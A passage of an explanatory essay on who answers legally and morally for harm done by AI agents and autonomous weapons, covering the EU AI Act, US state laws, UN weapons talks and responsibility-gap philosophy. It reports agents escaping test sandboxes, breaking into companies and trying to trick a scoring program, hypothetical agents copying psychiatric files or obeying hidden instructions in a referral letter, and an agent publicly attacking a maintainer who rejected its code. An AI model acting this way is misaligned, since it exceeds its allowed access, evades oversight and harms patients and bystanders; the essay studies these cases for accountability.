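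**Human oversight.** The developer must design the system so that people can monitor it, notice unexpected behaviour, override it and stop it. The hospital must assign this work to trained staff with the authority to do it. This kind of oversight is suited to catching a bad ranking, which a nurse can see on her screen. She is much less likely to notice the agent opening 4,000 files at night, and she won't use a stop button if she doesn't know that anything is wrong. For an agent, adequate oversight probably has to include automatic alerts and limits on which files it can open.

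Before first use, the hospital must assess how the agent could affect people's rights (a **fundamental rights impact assessment**) and send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI systems. This duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. A private employer that uses AI for recruitment is generally exempt.

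**Incident reports.** If the agent causes a serious incident, the hospital must tell the developer, which must report it to the market surveillance authority. The developer generally has 15 days to report, but only ten if someone dies and two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. A breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights also counts as a serious incident, so a developer might have to report that its agent had read patients' files even if nobody was injured.

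The market surveillance authority must pass reports of such breaches to the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data-protection regulators. Those bodies can obtain documents that companies have to keep under the Act. If the documents do not settle whether someone broke the law, the bodies can ask for technical tests of the system. This could help a patient, who would struggle to get the same evidence herself.

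The articles on incident reports and rights authorities are outside the postponed chapter, but they depend on a system being high-risk, so they will probably have little effect before December 2027. Systems already in use by then have more time to comply. If the hospital had bought its agent in November 2027, the high-risk rules might not have applied to the agent until August 2030, unless its design changed significantly.

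### Can an impact assessment foresee an act that nobody asked for?

The hospital's assessment has to describe how staff will use the agent for its intended purpose, which groups of people that use is likely to affect, what could harm them, how humans will oversee the agent and what the hospital will do if something goes wrong. A conscientious hospital would consider whether the agent might rank a patient too low or do worse with patients who speak little Dutch. But it could easily overlook the risk that the agent will read psychiatric files, because reading them isn't part of the agent's intended purpose.

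The Act also refers to "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means using a system outside its intended purpose as a result of foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. This fits poorly when an agent opens files it does not need, because nobody is using it to open them. The more promising argument is that the risk arises while the hospital is using the agent as intended, for triage. Article 9, which governs the developer's own risk assessment, supports this argument because it covers foreseeable risks that a system can pose when people use it for its intended purpose. The relevant intention is the hospital's, so the agent's behaviour during triage can be a risk even if nobody expected it.

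| What the triage agent does | Would a good assessment cover it? |
|---|---|
| It uses a doctor's password to look up blood results that would help it rank a patient | Probably, since it is doing its assigned job and agents have taken such shortcuts before |
| It copies psychiatric files at night because training rewarded it for gathering information | In principle, but the hospital can hardly foresee this unless the developer warns it |
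| It emails patient records to a fraudster because a referral letter contains hidden instructions | Yes, since both the fraud and the interaction with outside text are foreseeable |

People and companies with no connection to the hospital are harder to include. The hospital has to consider people likely to be affected by its use of the agent in the emergency department. It would naturally list patients and perhaps staff, but not a company in another country whose server the agent might break into.

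An assessor could find more of these risks by first listing the agent's logins, tools and network connections. The list would show that the agent can open psychiatric records and contact outside computers, whatever its assigned task. The Act does not clearly require such a list, but the AI Office must produce a template questionnaire for these assessments and could ask for the list there.

### Does the Act cover a model that is still being tested?

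Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a system or model reaches the market or enters service. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research before release.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, partly to check that it complies with the Act. Although the agents in OpenAI's July hacking test ended up attacking a real company, the test does not fit that definition well because OpenAI intended to keep it in an isolated environment.

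Commission officials have nevertheless claimed some power over such incidents. One told Euronews that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the law could be enforced "starting from the testing phase" after a loss of control of that kind. Four members of the European Parliament, including the Act's lead negotiator Brando Benifei, say that it does not apply to testing, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

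The unnamed official's rule is hard to find in the Act's text, because Article 2(8) depends on when an activity takes place and does not mention its effects. The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which covers systemic risks from a model's *development* and would lose much of its meaning if the Act ignored everything before release. The Commission told Soares that the Article 55 duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. This reading works for a model that the developer eventually sells, but less well for one that never leaves the laboratory.

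The Commission may also be able to point to a model that was not experimental. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI said the July incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol as well as a more capable pre-release model. If Sol was already on the European market, OpenAI could not claim that the test preceded Sol's release. It could still reply that the unreleased model caused most of the damage.

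### What the Commission has done since July

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their summer incidents before they became public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 2 August the AI Office gained powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The Office can evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

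Later that month, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of advanced models. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Such requests come before any formal proceedings, but companies can be fined for misleading answers. According to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the AI Office also wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

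In September, the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to send it a required report about an incident in May, when models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. By treating the report as compulsory, the Commission was already assuming that the Act covers at least some incidents during testing.

On 6 November the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had recorded and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. This seriously weakens any system that relies on developers to report their own failures.

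Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* (4 December) cites unnamed sources as saying that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The sources suggested that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found either company in breach of the Act.

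Even a successful case might change little. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer facing market restrictions could say it had shut the model down and switched to another. He wants regulators to specify which safeguards they can require, such as cutting off internet access until a developer has fixed a problem. For models in testing, such safeguards seem more useful than a recall, because those models are not on the market. The AI Office also has only around 125 staff, which Benifei considers far too few.

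### What an affected person can do

Suppose the agent in Ghent copies a patient's psychiatric file. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority. If the same company built the agent and the model inside it, the AI Office, not the national authority, supervises the agent. The regulator must take the complaint into account, but the Act does not entitle the patient to a decision on it or a remedy.

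She has even less standing to complain about the model itself, because the Act gives that formal right only to companies that build their own systems on the model. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) reports that the Commission has set up confidential channels through which employees and users can report suspected violations. Those channels may matter more than patients' complaints, since employees are much more likely to know that an agent has escaped.

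Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If the agent ranked the patient as non-urgent and she believes this harmed her health, she could ask the hospital what part the agent played in the decision and what the main reasons for the decision were. Like the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, Article 86 does not help her find out why the agent copied her file.

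The AI Act does not give victims a right to claim damages, and they receive nothing from the fines. Consumer organisations can ask a court to stop an infringement that harms consumers collectively. A breach of the Act can also help someone who sues under another law, for instance by leading a court to presume that the agent was a defective product.

### California, Illinois and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers unreleased models more plainly. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The plan must cover the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

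Developers must also report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The definition covers four situations:

- someone gets unauthorised access to a model's internal settings, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour

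A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control.

KQED reports that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face intrusion because the law covers only incidents that injure people or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That is right about the first three situations, since nobody was hurt and the known losses were far below $1 billion. The fourth is less clear because it does not require injury. OpenAI's agents got around its controls and tried to trick the scoring program. The exclusion may not apply, because the test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of the developer. But California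 would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI rather than just exploited a flaw in its software, and that the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely.

When the law applies, the developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state does not have to publish the report. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, and the law does not let victims sue for compensation.

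Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits, which could help with the problem Virkkunen described because an outsider may find failures the company has missed. An auditor who had examined OpenAI's test environments in June might have discovered that agents were already getting out. To catch such a problem, an auditor would need to be able to inspect internal tests as well as the company's written policies.

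New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and creates a state office to oversee developers. The version that legislators first passed, in June 2025, counted a model acting autonomously, other than at a user's request, as a safety incident if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. That definition fits the July intrusion well, but New York later replaced it with one close to California's, so a similar break-in next year might still go unreported.

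## What if the system belongs to a state?

The EU's AI Act exempts systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, so its rules on testing and incident reports do not cover an army's own AI. People abroad who are harmed by such a system mostly depend on international law. It has long held states responsible for soldiers who disobey orders, but lawyers wrote its rules for people and institutions. Autonomous weapons are the most closely studied example. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), a person who activates one may not know precisely what it will strike, when or where.

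### When an act counts as the state's own

The main rules come from articles that the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, drafted over several decades. The articles are not a treaty, but courts regard most of them as binding customary law. A state is responsible when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. It must then stop the breach and repair the harm.

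The conduct of a state's organs, such as its ministries, courts and army, counts as the state's own. Article 7 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) covers an organ acting in its official capacity "even if it exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions". In the *Caire* case (1929), two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French citizen and shot him when he did not pay. Mexico was responsible because they had acted as officers and used the means the army gave them. A soldier who kills someone in a purely private quarrel generally falls outside Article 7.

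Suppose an army launches a drone to destroy tanks in a ten-kilometre square of open country. The drone leaves the square, crosses a border and destroys a bus. Whether the state is responsible may depend on how a court classifies the drone.

| Classification | Why the state might answer for the strike | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| An organ | Article 7 covers conduct that contravenes instructions | An organ is a person or entity, and no state is known to give a weapon that status |
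| A tool | The soldiers who launched it are part of an organ, the army | The victims must show that the launch, or what followed from it, broke a rule |
| Neither | Only if officials failed in a separate duty, such as preventing the harm | A state could shed responsibility by replacing soldiers with machines |

The tool view fits existing law best. If a missile flies off course, the strike is still attributed to the state that fired it, without any need for Article 7. The third answer is hard to defend because, under it, a state would benefit from giving up control.

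Besides attribution, state responsibility requires a breach of an international obligation. The articles do not require fault, but some of these obligations do. The ban on attacking civilians concerns what the attacker aims at, and the duty to take precautions requires only what is feasible. An army that had tested its drone thoroughly could say that hitting the bus was an accident and that it broke neither rule. Treating the drone as an organ of the state would help the victims here, because the drone's selection of the bus would count as the state's own. Even then, a court would have to decide whether mistaking a bus for a tank counts as attacking civilians or only as an error.

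The neighbouring country could also complain that the drone had violated its territory, a claim that depends less on what anyone intended. The attacking state might plead force majeure, meaning that an unforeseen event beyond its control made it impossible to comply. Article 23 rules out that excuse if the state's own conduct contributed to the event or if the state had assumed the risk. Launching a weapon known to be unpredictable seems to meet both conditions.

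States can agree to a stricter rule. Under a 1972 treaty, a country that launches a space object is liable for damage the object does on the ground, without proof of fault. After a Soviet nuclear-powered satellite scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million. No similar treaty covers autonomous weapons.

If a private contractor operates the drone, the state is responsible when it has given the company governmental powers by law, or when the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice interpreted control narrowly in *Nicaragua* (1986). It found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels, but held that it was not responsible for their abuses because it had not been shown to control the operations in which they were committed.

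### Sparrow's argument

State responsibility leads to compensation or an apology. Many people also want an individual to answer for a wrongful killing. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that autonomous weapons can make this impossible. He imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The machine has not malfunctioned or misidentified them. Sparrow thinks a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for such deaths, and he rejects the three obvious candidates.

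Sparrow accepts that a careless programmer is to blame. But he argues that if she warned the army that the system might attack the wrong targets, the army accepted the risk by using it. He also argues that the more a system learns and chooses for itself, the less its choices can be attributed to her. He compares her to a parent whose child has grown up and left home. This comparison is generous to programmers, who, unlike parents, can test how a system responds to thousands of simulated surrenders before releasing it. It fits better for an engineer who wrote a small part of the system and had no say in its release.

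Commanders already answer for weapons that sometimes miss. Sparrow replies that an autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, so the commander's orders no longer determine whom it kills, and blaming him for the choice would be unfair. This step is the most open to challenge, because a commander who shells a village with inaccurate guns can be blamed for choosing to endanger everyone in it, even though he couldn't control which houses were hit. Sparrow's objection holds only for a commander who had good reason to trust the weapon.

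Sparrow argues that punishing a machine makes no sense unless it can suffer, and few people dispute this for existing systems. Engineers could retrain or scrap the drone, but the families of the dead would hardly regard that as justice.

The remaining problem is narrower than Sparrow's conclusion suggests. If the designers tested the weapon properly and the commander used it sensibly, nobody may deserve blame for killing the surrendering soldiers. Wars already cause deaths for which nobody is to blame, as when a well-maintained guided bomb fails to steer. But a human pilot who bombed those soldiers would be a war criminal, so replacing him with a machine leaves nobody to blame where someone otherwise would have been. Whether that alone makes such weapons wrong depends on how important it is to have someone to blame, and Sparrow considers it very important.

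### Why command responsibility does not fill the gap

Military law has a doctrine that seems to fit this problem. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes a military commander criminally responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control, even if he did not order them. He is responsible if he knew or should have known about the crimes and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

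But a commander is responsible only if the forces committed a crime, and most war crimes require intent and knowledge. A drone has neither in the legal sense, so it cannot commit such a crime for its commander to answer for. Victims of a company's AI face the same obstacle in vicarious liability. It is also unclear what a commander's duty to punish offenders means when the offender is a machine. Commanders are hard to convict even when their subordinates are human. The ICC convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, over murders, rapes and pillage by his troops in a neighbouring country, but its appeals judges acquitted him in 2018, largely because they thought the trial judges had misjudged what he could have done from a distance.

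Prosecutors would do better to charge the commander with his own crime. In May 1995 Milan Martić, a leader of the rebel Serbs in Croatia, ordered rocket attacks on Zagreb that killed seven people. The rockets scattered small bombs over a wide area, and his forces fired them at maximum range. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found that the rockets could not hit specific targets and treated their use on a crowded city as evidence that Martić was attacking civilians. An officer who released a drone over a town, knowing that it often confused buses with tanks, would be in a similar position.

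The tribunal also accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians. ICC judges have generally read the Rome Statute as requiring more, so an officer who was only reckless might escape conviction there. His own country could still choose to try him in a military court.

### Human Rights Watch and its critics

In *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, Human Rights Watch argued that these obstacles together create an accountability gap. Courts could convict only people who meant to misuse the weapon or knew what it would do. Civil claims would be little more effective, because governments and their contractors have broad immunity and most victims live far from the courts that could hear them. Human Rights Watch concluded that countries should ban fully autonomous weapons.

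In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Relatives brought civil claims against the United States and the companies that had built the ship's air-defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an appeals court dismissed all the claims because the deaths arose from combat. The captain had ordered the missiles fired, but a claim over an autonomous attack would meet the same immunity.

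Those who doubt that there is an accountability gap reply that state responsibility still applies. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice, and the two governments settled in 1996. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting liability. But this compensation took eight years and required a government willing to bring the case. Families whose own state had killed their relatives, or whose state wanted good relations with the attacker, would have had no such help.

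A second reply is that commanders already answer for reckless deployment, which is true within the limits described above. A third is that armies can restrict how a weapon is used before deploying it, so that fewer unexplained attacks happen. ThePrint reports that Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the UN's expert talks, spoke only of "supposed accountability gaps" when he summarised the case for new rules. "Gap" seems too strong a word for the whole field. It fits cases where a careful commander's weapon causes harm by acting unexpectedly, and cases where victims have a good claim in theory but no court to bring it to.

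### Has any weapon attacked outside its orders?

No public evidence firmly establishes that an autonomous weapon has chosen a target against its instructions, but there is some evidence of weapons attacking without approval for each strike. Activists say that drones able to do this have been used in a few places but not widely (Africanews, *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'*, 2026). Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a drone struck by itself, because it leaves the same wreckage as a piloted one.

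The most cited incident took place in Libya in 2020. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that drones and autonomous weapons such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2 had hunted down retreating fighters, and that these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not say clearly whether the Kargu-2 had been in autonomous mode or had killed anyone, and its manufacturer said that an operator had to approve attacks. If the panel was right, the weapon did what somebody had programmed it to do.

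In 2023 a US Air Force colonel, Tucker Hamilton, described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone killed its operator because he kept stopping it from earning points. This story is not evidence, because the Air Force denied that any such simulation had taken place, and Hamilton said he had misspoken and had meant a thought experiment.

The documented failures involve older automation and people who trusted it. In Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen. The agents that broke into companies in 2026 are better evidence that software can exceed the limits its operators set, but they were not weapons, and they differ greatly from a drone built to recognise the outline of a tank.

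### Life, dignity and a remedy

In war, a soldier may kill an enemy fighter without warning. But armed forces must distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and take feasible precautions. The right to life still applies, but the UN's Human Rights Committee considers that killings that comply with the law of war are generally not arbitrary.

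Police must follow a much stricter rule. The European Convention on Human Rights allows them to use lethal force only when absolutely necessary, for instance to save someone from violence. In *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995), British soldiers had shot dead three IRA members in Gibraltar because they honestly but wrongly believed the three were about to detonate a bomb. The European Court of Human Rights found that the UK had breached the right to life through the way the authorities planned and controlled the operation, although it did not fault the soldiers for acting on their belief. This reasoning suits autonomous systems well because a victim's family could ask why officials sent the machine, what information and instructions they gave it and who could have stopped it, without having to find a guilty person or explain the machine's behaviour.

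Dignity is the most contested of the three. Christof Heyns, then a UN expert on unlawful killings, said in 2013 that machines should not have the power of life and death over people. On this view, when a machine kills someone because a sensor matched him to a profile, nobody has considered whether to spare him. But an artillery crew does not consider its victims individually either, and a civilian might reasonably prefer an accurate machine to a frightened soldier. The objection is stronger in policing, where officers must judge whether a particular person is an immediate threat and whether they could arrest him instead.

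An effective remedy would depend on records of what the weapon detected, which limits it had and who set them. Without those records, the attacking state could blame the software and nobody could disprove that claim.

### What "meaningful human control" is for

The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Its supporters want a human to make the legal judgements that machines cannot, to treat the decision to kill as a serious moral matter, and to be available to answer for it afterwards. A person who presses a button whenever a screen turns red may do none of these things, as the Patriot crew's one minute to decide suggests. Someone who understands the weapon and has set careful limits on its use may have more control, even if she approves no individual strike.

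The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft from the UN group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons, described what such confinement could involve. It said states should limit a weapon's types of target, where and how long it operates, and how many attacks it can make. They should also be able to deactivate the weapon in time, and the weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention. The draft would also have banned any use in which the weapon's effects could not be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires.

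The army's drone already had two of these limits, since it was instructed to attack tanks and to stay in the square. Limits that exist only in software can fail, as both of these did. Physical limits are more dependable. A drone with fuel for fifteen kilometres cannot reach a city a hundred kilometres away, even if its software fails. Setting limits beforehand also makes accountability easier, because a court can examine an officer's decision to authorise a week-long hunt across a populated province.

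### Where the UN talks stand

The 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. In early September 2026 the expert group agreed on a non-binding text that covers any system *capable* of selecting and attacking targets without human intervention. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair recorded that neither the system's main function nor the purpose of its design matters. A weapon would therefore still be covered even if its manufacturer said it expected a human to approve each strike.

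States made major concessions to reach agreement. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others secured the removal of references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. These are the properties an investigator would need after an unexplained attack. The text also now refers only to the law of war instead of all international law, so it does not cover policing. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, France listed limits on a system changing its own mission among the missing elements. Those limits are the most relevant to weapons that act beyond their instructions.

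Countries also disagree about what they accepted. Turkey stated for the record that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. Russia said that each state should decide what form human control takes.

In October, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). But the convention works by consensus, and its review conference ended on 21 November with a weaker result. Members gave the experts two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate is to "develop" a text,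 according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, called this a missed opportunity. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. Infobae's *El CICR reclama un tratado internacional sobre armas autónomas* (2026) reports that the Committee sees AI's growing ability to operate outside the control of its developers and users as a reason for urgency.

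Any member can still block a binding protocol in 2028. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia never joined either treaty. If they also stayed out of a ban on autonomous weapons, it would not cover two of the countries most likely to build such weapons.

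## What if no person is to blame, or none can be found?

A version of Sparrow's argument about weapons applies to civilian AI. An AI agent may do serious harm even though everybody who built and used it behaved sensibly. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. People often confuse it with a practical problem, in which somebody probably did behave badly but nobody can find out who. If a careful clinic's agent copies patients' files, investigators could learn everything about the episode and still find nobody who deserves blame. If an agent of unknown origin publishes lies about a woman, its operator may deserve a great deal of blame, but she has nobody to sue. Better records would help her identify the operator, but in the clinic's case they would only confirm that nobody was at fault.

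### Matthias's argument

The term comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004). One of its examples is a lift system in an office tower that keeps learning from the way people move around the building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

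1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose differently.
2. A machine that learns while it works changes the rules it acts on, so its maker and its operator cannot predict or control some of what it does.
3. Nobody else has more control over those actions than they do.
4. It is therefore unfair to hold anybody responsible for them.

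Matthias thinks that giving up such machines is unrealistic and that supervising each one would often defeat its purpose. A program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist is no use if a pathologist has to check every result.

The second premise fits machines that keep learning in use better than models that stay fixed after release, but Matthias adds that makers cannot read what a neural network has learned, even if it is fixed.

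The first premise is more doubtful, because it leaves open what a person must have controlled. OpenAI did not control its agents when they entered Hugging Face, but it did control whether to resume the tests after agents had escaped. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling, without proper warnings, a lift that learns. If people can be blamed for choosing to sell or use an unpredictable machine, the responsibility gap covers only cases where they had good reason to make that choice and took sensible precautions.

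### Is there a gap at all?

Tigard (2020) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that the ways people hold each other responsible are flexible enough to cope with new machines. Besides blaming each other, people ask each other to explain themselves, put things right and do better next time, and someone can do all three without having controlled a machine's every move. Kiener (2025) goes further and thinks AI produces an abundance of responsible people. At the clinic, for example, one engineer rewarded the model for gathering information, another gave it access to every file and a manager decided not to pay for alerts.

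That describes most of the 2026 incidents well. But many small shares of responsibility do not necessarily add up to a large one. If each of those three people made a reasonable decision given what they knew, none of them deserves blame in proportion to the harm the patients suffered.

The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that result. They argue that bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable care, and that society tolerates this if the risk is as low as engineers can make it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reply that the comparison assumes what is in dispute. Bridge builders have established standards of care, while people still disagree about what reasonable care means in designing and using AI. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also object to letting engineers decide how much risk is acceptable,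 since the people exposed to it may disagree.

### The wish to punish

People may want someone punished even when nobody deserves it. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, cites experiments suggesting that people punish according to what they think a wrongdoer deserves, even when they claim to care more about deterrence. As machines take over more work, they will cause more harm, and the victims will look for a culprit. But a machine lacks the mental capacities to be one, and its makers may not have intended the harm or been reckless or grossly negligent. Danaher calls this mismatch between the wish to punish and the lack of anyone who deserves it a retribution gap.

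Danaher admits that this need not trouble a strict believer in just deserts, because nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. He worries more that frustrated people may pick a scapegoat, or lose faith in a legal system that seems unable to find anyone guilty. After the 2008 financial crisis, fines on banks did not satisfy a public that wanted to see bankers punished.

*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) argues that the intuitions behind this gap are unreliable. That is a good reason not to jail a blameless engineer, but it does not remove the public pressure. Danaher sees a benefit in such gaps in a later article, *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. Some decisions are terrible whichever way they go, such as which of two patients gets the last ventilator, and handing them to a machine could spare a doctor years of guilt. The family of the patient who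 died might welcome this less, because they may want to hear from someone who weighed his case.

### Blame on the nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries instead that people will find somebody to blame too easily. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the human operator of an automated system often takes the blame for its failures, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

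In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but its software never correctly recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television show on her phone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault, but so were the people who relied on one bored driver to catch every mistake. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the legal process was based on too narrow a view of who was in control.

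Office workers could soon be in a similar position. Suppose the clinic's agent asks its receptionist to approve 300 actions a day, and the 212th is a vague request to "sync records". She clicks yes because she has to keep approving requests to get any other work done. The agent then copies the psychiatric files, and the clinic's logs show that a human approved it.

Some theories of responsibility point the same way. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) analyses agents as chains of suppliers and recipients, in which each recipient is responsible for what it accepts. Burgess warns against looking for human scapegoats, yet his scheme gives the end user final responsibility for using the whole chain. That is hard on the receptionist, who had no say in building the chain and cannot see most of it.

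Elish and Matthias disagree about whether anyone will take the blame, but the errors they describe both come from asking only who controlled the machine at the moment of the accident. The answer to that question is either nobody or the person operating it. Investigators can usually find better candidates by asking who decided what the machine could reach and who was meant to be watching.

### What compensation can and cannot do

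Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divide the responsibility gap into four gaps, each of which deprives people of something different. In the examples below, an AI agent at a public hospital has copied a patient's psychiatric file.

| Gap | What is missing | At the hospital | Would paying the patient close it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Nobody there or at the developer was careless | No, but she would not be out of pocket |
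| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain her actions to the people they affect | The psychiatrist cannot tell her patient why the agent opened the file | No |
| Public accountability | A public body that can justify its conduct to citizens | The hospital refers questions to the developer, which cites trade secrets | No |
| Active responsibility | People who know that preventing harm is their job, and who can and want to do it | The engineer who connected the agent thought privacy was another team's concern | Partly, if the prospect of paying makes managers assign the job |

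Danaher considers gaps in compensation fairly easy to close. Strict liability, vicarious liability or a public fund could compensate victims without anyone having to prove fault. But a company can pay without explaining what happened. A settlement with a confidentiality clause might even widen the two accountability gaps, because the patient would give up her best chance of obtaining the logs. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that the cost may be too small to matter to very rich companies, and that liability law rarely applies to risky behaviour that happens to hurt nobody.

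They would rather arrange responsibility in advance. For everything important that a system does, at least one person involved in its design or use should understand its abilities and limits and know that she may have to answer for what it does. A manager who knowingly deploys an unpredictable agent can then deserve blame for that decision, even if she cannot explain what the agent did. This seems the best available answer to Matthias, provided that the person has the power to say no. Without that power, she would only be a crumple zone that the hospital had chosen in advance.

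### The agent that attacked a maintainer

None of this helps if nobody knows whose agent it was. In February 2026 an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted code to Matplotlib, a popular free program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the program, turned down the code. The project wanted a human behind each contribution and had set that simple task aside for beginners. The agent looked through Shambaugh's past work and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and of protecting his control over the project. It later posted an apology.

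The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people can install on their own computers, so no company had a list of operators or a way to turn the agent off. Its operator eventually wrote to Shambaugh anonymously, described the agent as an experiment and denied ordering the attack. However, the operator had given the agent standing instructions to hold strong opinions and not to back down.

Someone gave a combative agent a public platform and left it largely unsupervised, and a court could decide whether that was careless, so there is little of a responsibility gap here. Shambaugh's difficulty was finding that person. An American who wants to sue an anonymous critic can name the defendant as "John Doe" and ask the court to make a website disclose any information it has about who the critic is. But if the operator uses throwaway accounts, the website may have nothing useful to disclose.

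### What the state owes someone with nobody to sue

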